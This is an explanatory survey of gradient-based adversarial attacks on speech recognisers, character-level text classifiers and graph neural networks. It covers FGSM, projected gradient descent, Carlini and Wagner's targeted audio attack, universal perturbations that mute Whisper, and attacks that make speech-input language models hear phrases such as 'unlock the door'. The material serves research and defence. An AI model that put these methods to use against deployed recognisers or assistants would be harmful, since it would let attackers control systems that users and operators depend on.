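# Adversarial attacks on audio, text and graph classifiers, and their reliance on the model's gradients

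## What an adversarial example is and what the attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The change may be a faint noise added to a voice recording, a single altered letter in a news item, or a false friendship added to a social network. A person who hears the recording or reads the item would usually still classify it correctly. Researchers have built such examples against speech recognisers, text classifiers and graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network by combining information along its links. Most of the well-known methods use the gradient of the model's loss, and an attacker needs the model's parameters to compute that gradient exactly. Someone attacking a company's speech service from outside does not have those parameters, so it matters whether the attacks need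 the gradient or researchers use it only for convenience.

### The gradient and the backward pass

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of answers. The answer with the highest score is its prediction. The scores depend on the function's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The loss measures the classifier's error as a single number, which is low when the right answer gets a high score and high when it does not. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters while the inputs stay the same. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

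The attacker can use the gradient to find which changes will do that. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes and the others stay fixed. If a slope is 3, raising that number by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003.

A very small classifier can illustrate the attack. It takes three numbers, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. On the input (0.2, 0.1, 0.4), the score is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the classifier answers "yes", which we assume is correct. An attacker may change each number by at most 0.2. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) are the slopes of the score, so the attacker lowers the score by moving each number against the sign of its weight, which means decreasing the first and third and increasing the second. The new input is (0,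 0.3, 0.2), its score is 0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, and the answer changes to "no". Of the eight ways to move all three numbers up or down by 0.2, only this one takes the score below zero.

With only three weights, we can find the slopes by hand. A deep network has millions of weights in many layers, so we use a backward pass, which the same toy example can illustrate. A common loss for the correct answer "yes" is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. The forward pass computes s = 0.5 and then the loss, about 0.474, and keeps the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the loss and computes its slope with respect to s, −0.378, once. It then multiplies this slope by each weight to get the slopes for the three inputs, which are −0.755, 0.378 and −0.189. In a deep network this procedure, called backpropagation, moves back one layer at a time and at each layer reuses what it computed for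 the layer above.

This reuse is why a gradient takes so little computation. For a function with n inputs and one output, a single backward pass gives all n slopes, while the forward version of the method needs n passes (*Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, 2015). According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), computing the full gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once. The backward pass also needs more memory, because the computer has to store the values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Without access to the inside of the model, an attacker could still estimate each slope by slightly changing one coordinate and measuring the change in the loss. For a one-second recording with 16,000 coordinates, estimating one gradient this way takes 16,001 runs of the model.

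Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct answer, θ the parameters, J the loss and ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to the input. The number ε is the most that any coordinate may move. Because this limit applies to each coordinate separately, the method moves each one by the full ε, even where the slope is shallow, so the formula uses only the sign of each slope. In the toy example the signs are (−, +, −) and ε is 0.2, which gives the change made above. For a linear classifier like this one, the method finds the most damaging change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1,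 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network, trained on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered in the same way.

They also offered an explanation of why such small changes are enough. Suppose a linear score has n weights of average size m, and the attack moves each input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. With 16,000 weights of equal size, the shift is 16,000εm. Random noise of the same loudness, which moves each input up or down by ε, typically shifts the score by only about 126εm (the square root of 16,000 times εm), because most of the changes cancel.

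It is unclear whether this explanation carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear for it to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that in piecewise-linear networks, an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that a single gradient-sign step could make a speech recogniser err but could not make it produce a chosen sentence. The gradient is a reliable guide only near the input where it is computed, so a single long step on a strongly curved model soon goes too far for it to be useful. Many later attacks take short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent does this and also moves the input back into the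 permitted region whenever a step takes it outside.

Research on adversarial examples for deep networks began with images in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier fail. Most of the basic methods and measures come from the image work that followed. Images suited this research because anyone can compare two pictures, and because pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can apply the gradient directly. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) say that dating the wider field to 2014 is a mistake. They trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter and leave it readable.

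### Sound, text and graphs as inputs

Of audio, text and graphs, digital audio is the most like an image. Carlini and Wagner describe a recording as a list of signed 16-bit whole numbers, 16,000 for each second, each giving the position of the sound wave at one instant on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767. The smallest possible change is one unit, about 0.003% of the largest value, so an attacker can treat the recording as continuous and round at the end. The recogniser they attacked begins by cutting the waveform into 50 frames a second and converting each into a summary of its frequencies. A neural network then gives a probability for each character in every frame, and a decoding step assembles a sentence. As Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) point out in *SoK*, engineers designed the frequency step by hand, whereas image classifiers usually take raw pixels. An attacker who wants the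 gradient with respect to the waveform must therefore extend the backward pass through the frequency step.

Text can't be changed in such small steps. A character-level classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, where the character's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If the alphabet were only a, b and c, a would be (1, 0, 0) and b would be (0, 1, 0). The gradient is defined for every entry, including the zeros, but moving a thousandth of the way from a to b gives (0.999, 0.001, 0), which doesn't represent any character.

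A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are linked, such as people linked by friendship or scientific papers linked by citations. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) represents a graph as two tables of zeros and ones. The adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 where they don't, so links are discrete, as letters are in text. The feature matrix has a row for every node and a column for every property, such as whether a paper contains a given word. The usual task is to predict each node's class, such as a paper's topic, from a few nodes whose class is known. Each layer of the neural network mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, so the prediction for one node depends on other nodes, and an attacker may be able to change it without touching that node.

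With discrete inputs, the attacker cannot choose a small ε. Replacing one letter changes one coordinate from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and adding a link changes a 0 to a 1. The gradient can still be used to estimate the effect on the loss. For a letter, the estimate is the slope along the new symbol's coordinate minus the slope along the old one's. But the slope is only accurate very near the starting point, and the loss may curve enough over a full unit to make the estimate poor or even give it the wrong sign. The attacker also has many possible changes to search. A text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single replacements, and a graph of 2,000 nodes has 1,999,000 pairs whose link an attacker could add or remove. Pairs and triples of changes are far more numerous, and two changes together may have an effect that neither has alone.

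Zügner and colleagues judged methods that follow the gradient unsuitable for discrete data and designed a search around a simplified model. A few months earlier, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had used the gradient on text to rank possible replacements. The two positions are compatible, because an attacker can use the gradient to shortlist discrete changes and then try out the highest-ranked ones.

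### Measuring the size of a change

An attack needs a limit, since anyone can change a model's answer by replacing the whole input. This limit, called the attacker's budget, is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one. Image research settled on three measures of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes them and warns that none matches human perception perfectly. The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate.

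These distance measures can rank the same two changes differently. The change in the toy example, (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), has an L0 distance of 3, an L2 distance of about 0.35 and an L∞ distance of 0.2. The attacker could instead have lowered only the first coordinate by 0.3, which brings the score to −0.1 and also flips the answer. That change has distances of 1 in L0, 0.3 in L2 and 0.3 in L∞. It is smaller than the first change in L0 and L2 but larger in L∞, so an L∞ budget of 0.2 rules it out. A claim that a model withstands "small" changes therefore means little without the measure used.

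For sound, Carlini and Wagner adapted L∞ to loudness. They convert the peak of the added noise and the peak of the original recording to decibels with the formula 20 · log₁₀(peak), then subtract the recording's value from the noise's. The result is negative when the noise is quieter than the speech. At −20 dB, the noise peaks at a tenth of the original's peak, and at −40 dB, a hundredth. The average in their first experiment was −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the original's peak amplitude. Because the measure uses only peaks, a single click and a steady hiss can get the same value.

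Not every paper that reports decibels uses this formula. A later study of vocal masks, also titled *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), takes 10 · log of the ratio of the altered recording's sound intensity to the original's, so its figures can't safely be compared directly with Carlini and Wagner's.

The natural measure for text is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Turning "mood" into "moo" takes one edit, while turning "form" into "from" takes two, because swapping neighbouring characters does not count as a single edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead count replacements, so a text with r replaced characters lies within an L0 distance of r. This L0 distance is measured over characters; in the one-hot lists, each replacement changes two numbers. When characters are only replaced,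 the count is never less than the edit distance. Insertions can widen the gap between the two measures, because every character after the new one moves along by one place. Turning "past" into "pas!t" is one edit, but it changes the fourth and fifth positions, and an insertion in a long word could change many more.

On graphs, the basic measure is the number of edges flipped, meaning links added or removed. Zügner and colleagues add the number of flipped edges to the number of flipped features and require that the total not exceed a budget Δ. They count each pair of nodes once, although an undirected link occupies two cells of the adjacency matrix. Under this measure, adding five links to a node uses 5 of the budget whether the node already had few links or many.

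### When the attack happens and what it must achieve

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before the model trains on them. Poisoning is usually harder to compute because the model's parameters are not yet fixed. The attacker must predict what parameters training will produce from the altered data, so each candidate change poses its own training problem.

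Attacks on a trained model are easy to distinguish from attacks on its training data when the target is a speech recogniser, which is trained before it is used. The distinction is less clear for graphs, because the model usually trains on the whole graph, including the nodes whose class it will later have to predict, with only their labels missing. Zügner and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters a test node therefore also alters the training data, and that the realistic test is to retrain the model on the changed graph. Researchers also run a simpler experiment, in which they keep the parameters learned from the clean graph. A result from one set-up may not hold in the other, because retraining may undo the damage or add to it.

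Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct answer. A targeted attack must produce a specific answer chosen in advance, so the attacker lowers the loss for that answer. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but they differ greatly in speech recognition, where the possible outputs are all the sentences the system could write down. Carlini and Wagner consider most untargeted attacks on speech uninteresting, because making a system write "sentense" instead of "sentence" is of little use.

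The word "targeted" also has a second meaning. Biggio and Roli use it for attacks on particular inputs or users, whatever wrong answer results, and separately call the error "specific" or "generic" depending on whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Graph researchers tend to use "targeted" the same way. Their targeted attacks try to get one chosen node misclassified, often into any wrong class, and speech researchers would call an attack that accepts any wrong class untargeted.

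### What the attacker may know

The amount of access an attacker has decides where a gradient can come from, if there is to be one.

| Access | What the attacker has | Where a gradient can come from |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's architecture and parameters | The target itself, exactly |
| Grey-box | The training data, but not the target's parameters | A surrogate model trained on those data |
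| Query-only, with scores | The target's score for each answer | An estimate from many queries |
| Query-only, final answers | The winning answer and nothing else | A rougher estimate, from inputs where the answer changes |
| Zero-query transfer | Another model, and no contact with the target beforehand | That other model |

A white-box attacker, strictly defined, knows more than is needed to compute the gradient. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, defines this attacker as also knowing the training data and any defences. An attack designed around a known defence is called adaptive. The fast gradient sign method needs only the architecture, the parameters and the input with its correct answer. Vassilev and colleagues grant that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but defend it as a way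 of testing a system against the worst case. The assumption also sometimes holds in practice. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, note that normally only a developer's own staff know a model this well, but that open-source models are particularly exposed.

"Grey-box" is a much looser term. Vassilev and colleagues use it for anything between full and minimal knowledge. Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker knows which features and what kind of learning algorithm the system uses, but doesn't have its training data or parameters and must collect similar data elsewhere. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) use the term for an attacker who needs full access to the victim model only while training a generator of adversarial examples. That attack still uses the target's exact gradients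 to train the generator, so it doesn't show that an attacker can do without them.

The sense in the table is the common one in work on graphs. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) specifies that the attacker knows the links, the features and the true labels, but not the target's architecture or parameters. Such an attacker trains their own model, called a surrogate, to stand in for the target and computes gradients on it. The attacker still needs to know a great deal. For a social network, this would include the complete list of who is connected to whom.

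Query-only attackers, whom most of the literature calls black-box, can send inputs to the target and see its outputs. If the target returns scores, they can estimate slopes by the nudging method described earlier. If it returns only the final answer, a tiny nudge almost never changes that answer, so the estimated slopes are almost always zero. The attacker then has to find inputs close to the boundary between two answers and explore from there. Vassilev and colleagues list methods of both sorts, including some that search at random without any gradient.

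An adversarial example transfers when an attacker makes it on one model, the surrogate, and it also fools another, the target. In the strictest version of a transfer attack, the attacker never queries the target and sends it only the finished example. In other attacks that go by the same name, the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's answers to many queries. Even an attacker who sends no queries knows something about the target, which is why Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge". Anyone attacking a classifier knows what task it performs, and can guess from that roughly what data it was trained on and which changes to an input could affect its answer.

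## Gradient attacks on speech recognition

An attacker who has a speech recogniser's parameters can make it transcribe almost any recording as a sentence they choose. Carlini and Wagner showed this in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, and researchers have since repeated the attack on much newer systems. The attack lowers a loss that measures how far the recogniser is from producing the chosen sentence. The form of that loss depends on how the recogniser turns sound into text.

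### From sound wave to transcript

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech. Its frequency step, the mel-frequency cepstrum, summarises 50 frames of sound a second. A recurrent network processes these frames in order and passes a list of numbers from each frame to the next, so its output for one frame can depend on earlier sound. For every frame, it gives a probability to each letter, the space, and a "blank" symbol, written here as "_", that stands for no character.

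A one-second clip gives 50 sets of probabilities but may contain only ten or fifteen spoken letters, and the training data do not record which frames belong to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) scores a transcript without that information. An alignment is a sequence with one symbol per frame. We convert it to text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks, written "_". The alignment "a a b _ _ b" first becomes "a b _ b" and then "abb". Without the blanks, the two b's would have merged into one.

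The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it. Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three alignments reduce to "a": "a a" (0.16), "a _" (0.24) and "_ a" (0.24), so the probability of "a" is 0.64. Only "_ _" reduces to the empty transcript, with probability 0.36. The CTC loss of a phrase is minus the logarithm of its probability, so for "a" it is about 0.45. A real recording has too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently, and the result is differentiable.

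The recogniser must still choose one phrase, and it cannot try them all. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame and reduces the result. In the example, it picks the blank twice and returns nothing, although "a" is the more probable phrase. Beam search tracks several alignments at once and picks the most probable phrase under them, which here would be "a".

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

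Training lowers the CTC loss of what the speaker really said. Carlini and Wagner instead lowered the CTC loss of a target phrase t by adding a change δ to the recording x. They minimised

‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

Here ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 size of the change, c weights the target phrase against keeping the change small, and τ caps the change's peak loudness in decibels relative to the recording. They did not minimise the peak directly because they found that the optimisation then tends to oscillate around a solution. The peak depends on one sample at a time, so penalising it does not reduce the samples that are slightly quieter.

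The search starts with a high cap τ. At each step, the attacker backpropagates the loss through the network and the frequency step to every sample of the waveform, then adjusts all the samples together. Once the recogniser outputs exactly the target phrase t, the attacker lowers τ and continues from the current perturbation δ, until no solution fits under the cap. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when they ran ten in parallel.

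The researchers tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases as targets for each clip. An attempt counted as a success only if the transcription matched the target phrase exactly, and every attempt succeeded. The changes had an average loudness of −31 dB relative to the recording, and 95% of them lay between −15 dB and −45 dB, or from about 18% of the recording's peak down to 0.6%. Each extra character in the target phrase required a change about 0.1 dB louder, while longer recordings were easier to attack.

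The CTC loss is not ideal for an attacker, because it keeps falling after the attack has succeeded. If the recogniser already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the X has to change, but lowering the CTC loss also makes the A more certain, which uses up loudness for nothing. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried a margin loss. For each frame it is

max(highest score of any other symbol − score of the wanted symbol, 0)

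If the D that the attacker wants scores 0.3 and the X scores 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Once the D scores higher than the X, the loss is zero and the attacker gains nothing by widening the gap.

To use this loss, the attacker must know the target symbol for each frame. Carlini and Wagner took the alignment from a successful CTC-loss attack, held it fixed, and continued optimizing from that attack's δ. They also gave each frame its own weight c, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single c would have to be large enough for the hardest.

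The margin loss reduced the average distortion to −38 dB, less than half the previous amplitude, but the examples work reliably only against greedy decoding. Against beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but didn't match the target exactly. The margin loss makes one alignment the most probable choice in every frame, but a different phrase can still have a higher total probability over all its alignments, as "a" does in the two-frame example.

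Some other targets needed much more loudness, or much less. The figures below are averages, except the last, which is an upper limit.

| Goal | Loudness of the change | Share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, margin loss (greedy decoding only) | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Chosen phrase, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| 50 characters a second, one in every frame | −18 dB | 13% |
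| Empty transcript, starting from speech | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The attack on music also took 20,000 steps. Erasing speech is the easiest of these tasks, and Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that nearly spells the target. In a short recording, the attacker has to create characters that it doesn't contain.

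### Why a single step fails

A single gradient-sign step can spoil a transcript but not produce a chosen one. To find out why, Carlini and Wagner measured the CTC loss along two straight lines from an original recording, one in the gradient-sign direction and the other towards an adversarial example they had already found. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster in the gradient-sign direction, but it soon levelled off. Along the other line, it eventually fell below 10, the level at which the target phrase appeared. They attribute this to the conversion of audio to frequencies and to the recurrent network, which applies its nonlinear functions again at every frame. A crude step can be enough for an untargeted attack because any wrong word counts as success, but producing a chosen sentence requires every symbol to be right.

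Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found the same limit on two other recognisers, DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer, a newer kind of network that relates every part of its input to every other part. They measured the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. With a change of at most 0.01 per sample, a single step raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 10.9% to 78%, and seven steps raised it to 98%. However, the WER measured against the attacker's intended phrase stayed close to 100%. A much longer optimisation reduced that figure to 5% on DeepSpeech 2 and 4% on the Transformer.

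On DeepSpeech 2, the short attacks failed even with a cap of 0.2, whereas the long attack started with a cap of only 0.01. The short attacks therefore failed because they had too few steps, rather than too low a cap. The comparison is less conclusive for the Transformer, because the long attack started with a cap of 0.75.

### The earlier Houdini attack

Half a year before Carlini and Wagner, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, had started from a different complaint about the CTC loss. An attacker who wants to ruin a transcript wants a high WER, but the WER counts whole words and so has no useful gradient. The CTC loss is only a stand-in, and nothing guarantees that raising it raises the WER by much. They proposed a loss with two factors:

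P(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)) · WER(ŷ, y)

Here g is the network's score for a transcript, y is the correct transcript, ŷ is a wrong one, and γ is a standard normal random variable. The probability rises smoothly towards 1 as the wrong transcript's score overtakes the correct one's, so it supplies the gradient. The WER is a fixed weight that is larger for worse transcripts.

Cisse and colleagues tested the Houdini loss on a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, using 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. With the smallest change they tried, an attack using the CTC loss raised the word error rate (WER) from 12% to 20%. The Houdini loss produced a WER 2.3 times as high as the CTC loss did, with changes that listeners could barely detect.

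Their targeted attacks were much weaker. When they tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier", they got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the output was wrong but not necessarily closer to the target. They concluded that targeted attacks are much harder on speech than on the image tasks they had studied.

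Carlini and Wagner then produced every target transcription using the same CTC loss that Houdini had outperformed. Houdini's advantage was that it tracked the WER, which helps little when the attacker needs one exact sentence. The two teams also used different recognisers, recordings and optimisation methods, so their results alone cannot show which difference mattered most. Experiments by Żelasko and colleagues suggest that the length of the optimisation did.

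### Noise, compression and loudspeakers

Carlini and Wagner found that adding a little random noise to the quietest adversarial examples removes the target phrase from the transcript, even when the noise is too faint to affect the transcript of ordinary speech. They made an example that survives noise at −30 dB by averaging the loss over random noises during optimisation. This made the change to the audio about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude.

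To survive MP3 compression, the adversarial perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, more than five times the amplitude. Compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so the attack computed the gradient as if compression left the sound unchanged. Each step was therefore likely to be somewhat wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. This shows that a targeted attack on speech recognition can succeed with a gradient that is only roughly right, at least for this stage of the pipeline.

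None of Carlini and Wagner's examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. The attacker therefore had to pass the sound file directly to the model, and also needed complete knowledge of the model. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged both restrictions, which they expected later work to remove, and called the real-world threat limited.

Attacks played through a speaker remain difficult. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) adapts an earlier method to wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that learns from unlabelled speech before it is trained on transcripts. The attack sums the loss over more than 700 simulated rooms and penalises sound that a listener would notice. The best version took 11.5 hours to generate. In ten plays from a portable speaker to a laptop, it produced the exact phrase four times, and it was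 still audible as noise. Without the simulated rooms, the attack never succeeded. Ten plays of one sound on one pair of devices are weak evidence for a success rate, but they show that a gradient attack can work over the air.

### Newer recognisers

The best speech recognisers have long been more accurate than DeepSpeech, and they might also have been more resistant to attack. To test this, Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against seven models, using 100 recordings and up to 5,000 steps. They measured the loudness of the change by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the L2 size of the recording with that of the change. A higher SNR means a quieter change, and at 40 dB the change is a hundredth of the recording's size. These figures are not interchangeable with the peak decibels above.

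The attack succeeded every time on two Transformer models and three versions of wav2vec 2.0, with average SNRs between 32 and 40 dB. On two recurrent models it succeeded 66% and 91% of the time, and needed much louder changes to the audio. It was therefore easier to make the newer models transcribe a chosen sentence. But under untargeted projected gradient descent with only 100 steps, the Transformers held up better than the recurrent models. Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal, but it means that a single attack is a poor basis for ranking recognisers by robustness.

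Whisper, which OpenAI released with its parameters in 2022, was a harder test because it copes unusually well with ordinary noise. It uses an encoder and a decoder instead of CTC. The encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a sequence of internal features, and the decoder uses these to produce the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. The attacker's loss is the average negative log-probability of the target tokens, and the backward pass runs through the decoder and encoder to the waveform.

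Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the standard attack worked poorly on Whisper because the first token was hard to change, so they doubled that token's weight in the loss. The attack then produced the exact target sentence for between 9 and 17 of 17 recordings on each of nine Whisper models. With so few recordings, one more success adds about six percentage points to the success rate, so the differences between models mean little. On the largest model, the attack produced the target sentence for 14 recordings, but at an average SNR of 26.6 dB. This is noisier than the 30 dB limit Olivier and Raj had set for a successful attack.

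The untargeted results, from 75 recordings, are clearer. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, projected gradient descent raised the largest model's word error rate from 1.6% to 34%. White noise produced a similar error rate (33%) only when it was as strong as the speech, at a hundred times the amplitude of the adversarial perturbation.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) made the same comparison on 1,000 recordings in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, applying the same per-sample limit to attacks and random noise. Waveform values range from −1 to 1.

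| Largest change per sample | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, gradient attack | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | – | 3.9% | – |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

All of these figures are word error rates. A change of 0.02 is noticeable, and it lowered an automatic sound-quality score from 4.64 for clean speech to about 1.6. Random noise lowered the score almost as much but barely affected the transcripts, so the harm comes from the direction of the change, which the attacker gets from the gradient, and hardly at all from its size. The low figures for wav2vec 2.0 do not guarantee safety, because they come from 100 untargeted steps, and Olivier and Raj's 5,000-step targeted attack had succeeded on every recording they tried.

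*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that projected gradient descent raised the word error rate (WER) of Whisper's "small" model from 4.8% to 61%. A variant that also uses gradients at neighbouring points raised it to 79%. On the same altered recordings, versions of the model trained to resist such attacks had a WER of 8% to 10% for plain projected gradient descent and 30% to 39% for the variant. The recordings were made using the undefended model's gradients, so these lower rates do not show what an attacker who knew the defended model could do.

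### One sound for many recordings

These attacks can't be used on live speech, because the attacker needs the whole recording first and must compute a new change for each one. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes a single sound in advance and can add it to any speech, including live speech.

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, made a universal adversarial sound for DeepSpeech, about nine seconds long. Their algorithm adds the current sound to each training recording in turn. If the transcript is still too accurate, the algorithm takes gradient-sign steps that raise the CTC loss of the original transcript, adds the result to the universal sound, and clips the sum to the amplitude cap. They counted an attack as successful only when the edit distance between the transcripts before and after adding the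 sound was more than half the length of the original transcript.

On recordings that the algorithm had not used, the sound succeeded 89% of the time at an average of −32 dB, and 56% of the time at −42 dB. Random noise of the same size did far worse. Using one sound for all recordings meant giving up control over the output at the time, whereas Carlini and Wagner had obtained exact sentences at almost the same loudness. *DUAP* (2026) credits Zong and colleagues with later universal perturbations that force a specific transcript.

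Multilingual Whisper models have an extra weak point because they identify the language before they transcribe. Olivier and Raj used 70 training sentences to make one perturbation that pushes language identification towards Serbian. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 dB, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in all seven languages they tested.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, attacked a simpler target, the marker that Whisper's decoder produces to end a transcript. If this marker comes first, the transcript is empty. They optimised a 0.64-second sound to maximise the marker's probability across many recordings, capped its amplitude at 0.02 per sample, and placed it before the speech instead of mixing it in. With a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, the attack produced empty transcripts for at least 97.8% of unseen LibriSpeech clips.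 A random sound had no effect. The remaining clips were longer than average, but the attack still shortened their transcripts, from an average of 75 words to 11 on the "tiny" model and from 43 to 25 on the "medium" one.

The result fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that silence is the easiest output to force from a recogniser. On Whisper, the attacker has to control only one token, because that token ends decoding. The sounds also worked on more than 90% of recordings from three other English collections. They worked less well on translation. When Raina and colleagues had Whisper's "medium" model translate French speech into English, the sound for that model silenced only 10.5% of clips.

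*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) reports that the attack remains mostly effective on two small English-only models when the sound's amplitude is capped at 0.005, a quarter of the original cap, and its length is reduced to 0.4 seconds. Wong and Shen ran most settings only once, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. These sounds are also closely fitted to one set of parameters. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, a muting sound raised the WER of Whisper's undefended "small" model to 99.5%, but versions with adversarial training stayed at about 6%, almost the same as without an attack.

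In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to generate the disturbance, using gradients from wav2vec 2.0. This approach falls between using one fixed sound and optimising a new disturbance for each recording. The network receives the first few seconds of speech and a language model's guess at what the speaker will say next, and produces a three-second disturbance in about 0.6 seconds. At an SNR of 20 dB, the best setting raised the WER from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the effect of the best earlier attack on live speech. In some settings it even beat projected gradient descent, which had the exact gradient and the complete recording. With those advantages, projected gradient descent should have done at least as well, so the version used for comparison was probably weaker than it could have been.

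With universal sounds and trained generators, the attacker needs the gradient only during preparation. Someone with the model's parameters can do all the computation beforehand, and whoever plays the sound later needs neither the parameters nor much computing power.

The same methods now work on language models that take speech as input. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) introduces universal sounds that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the speaker is of a particular gender or uses a particular language. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) optimises universal sounds against the encoder, which converts audio into internal features, without using the language model behind it. For three chosen phrases, including "unlock the door", average success on other collections of recordings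 ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%. The wake phrase was the hardest, especially on one-second clips.

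## Gradient attacks on classifiers that read characters

An attacker can't change letters by tiny amounts, as they can with audio. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) therefore uses the gradient only to estimate which character replacement would raise the loss most. The attacker makes that replacement, recomputes the gradient on the altered text, and repeats the process until the classifier mislabels the text.

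### Scoring one substitution

Suppose we replace the letter a with the letter b at one position. As a vector v over all the one-hot entries of the text, the substitution has −1 at the entry for a, 1 at the entry for b, and zeros everywhere else. To estimate the change in the loss J, we multiply each entry of v by the slope for that entry and add up the results. Only two terms are not zero:

∇J · v = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

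Here x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for a and b at that position. One forward and one backward pass give all the derivatives needed to estimate the effect of every possible substitution at every position.

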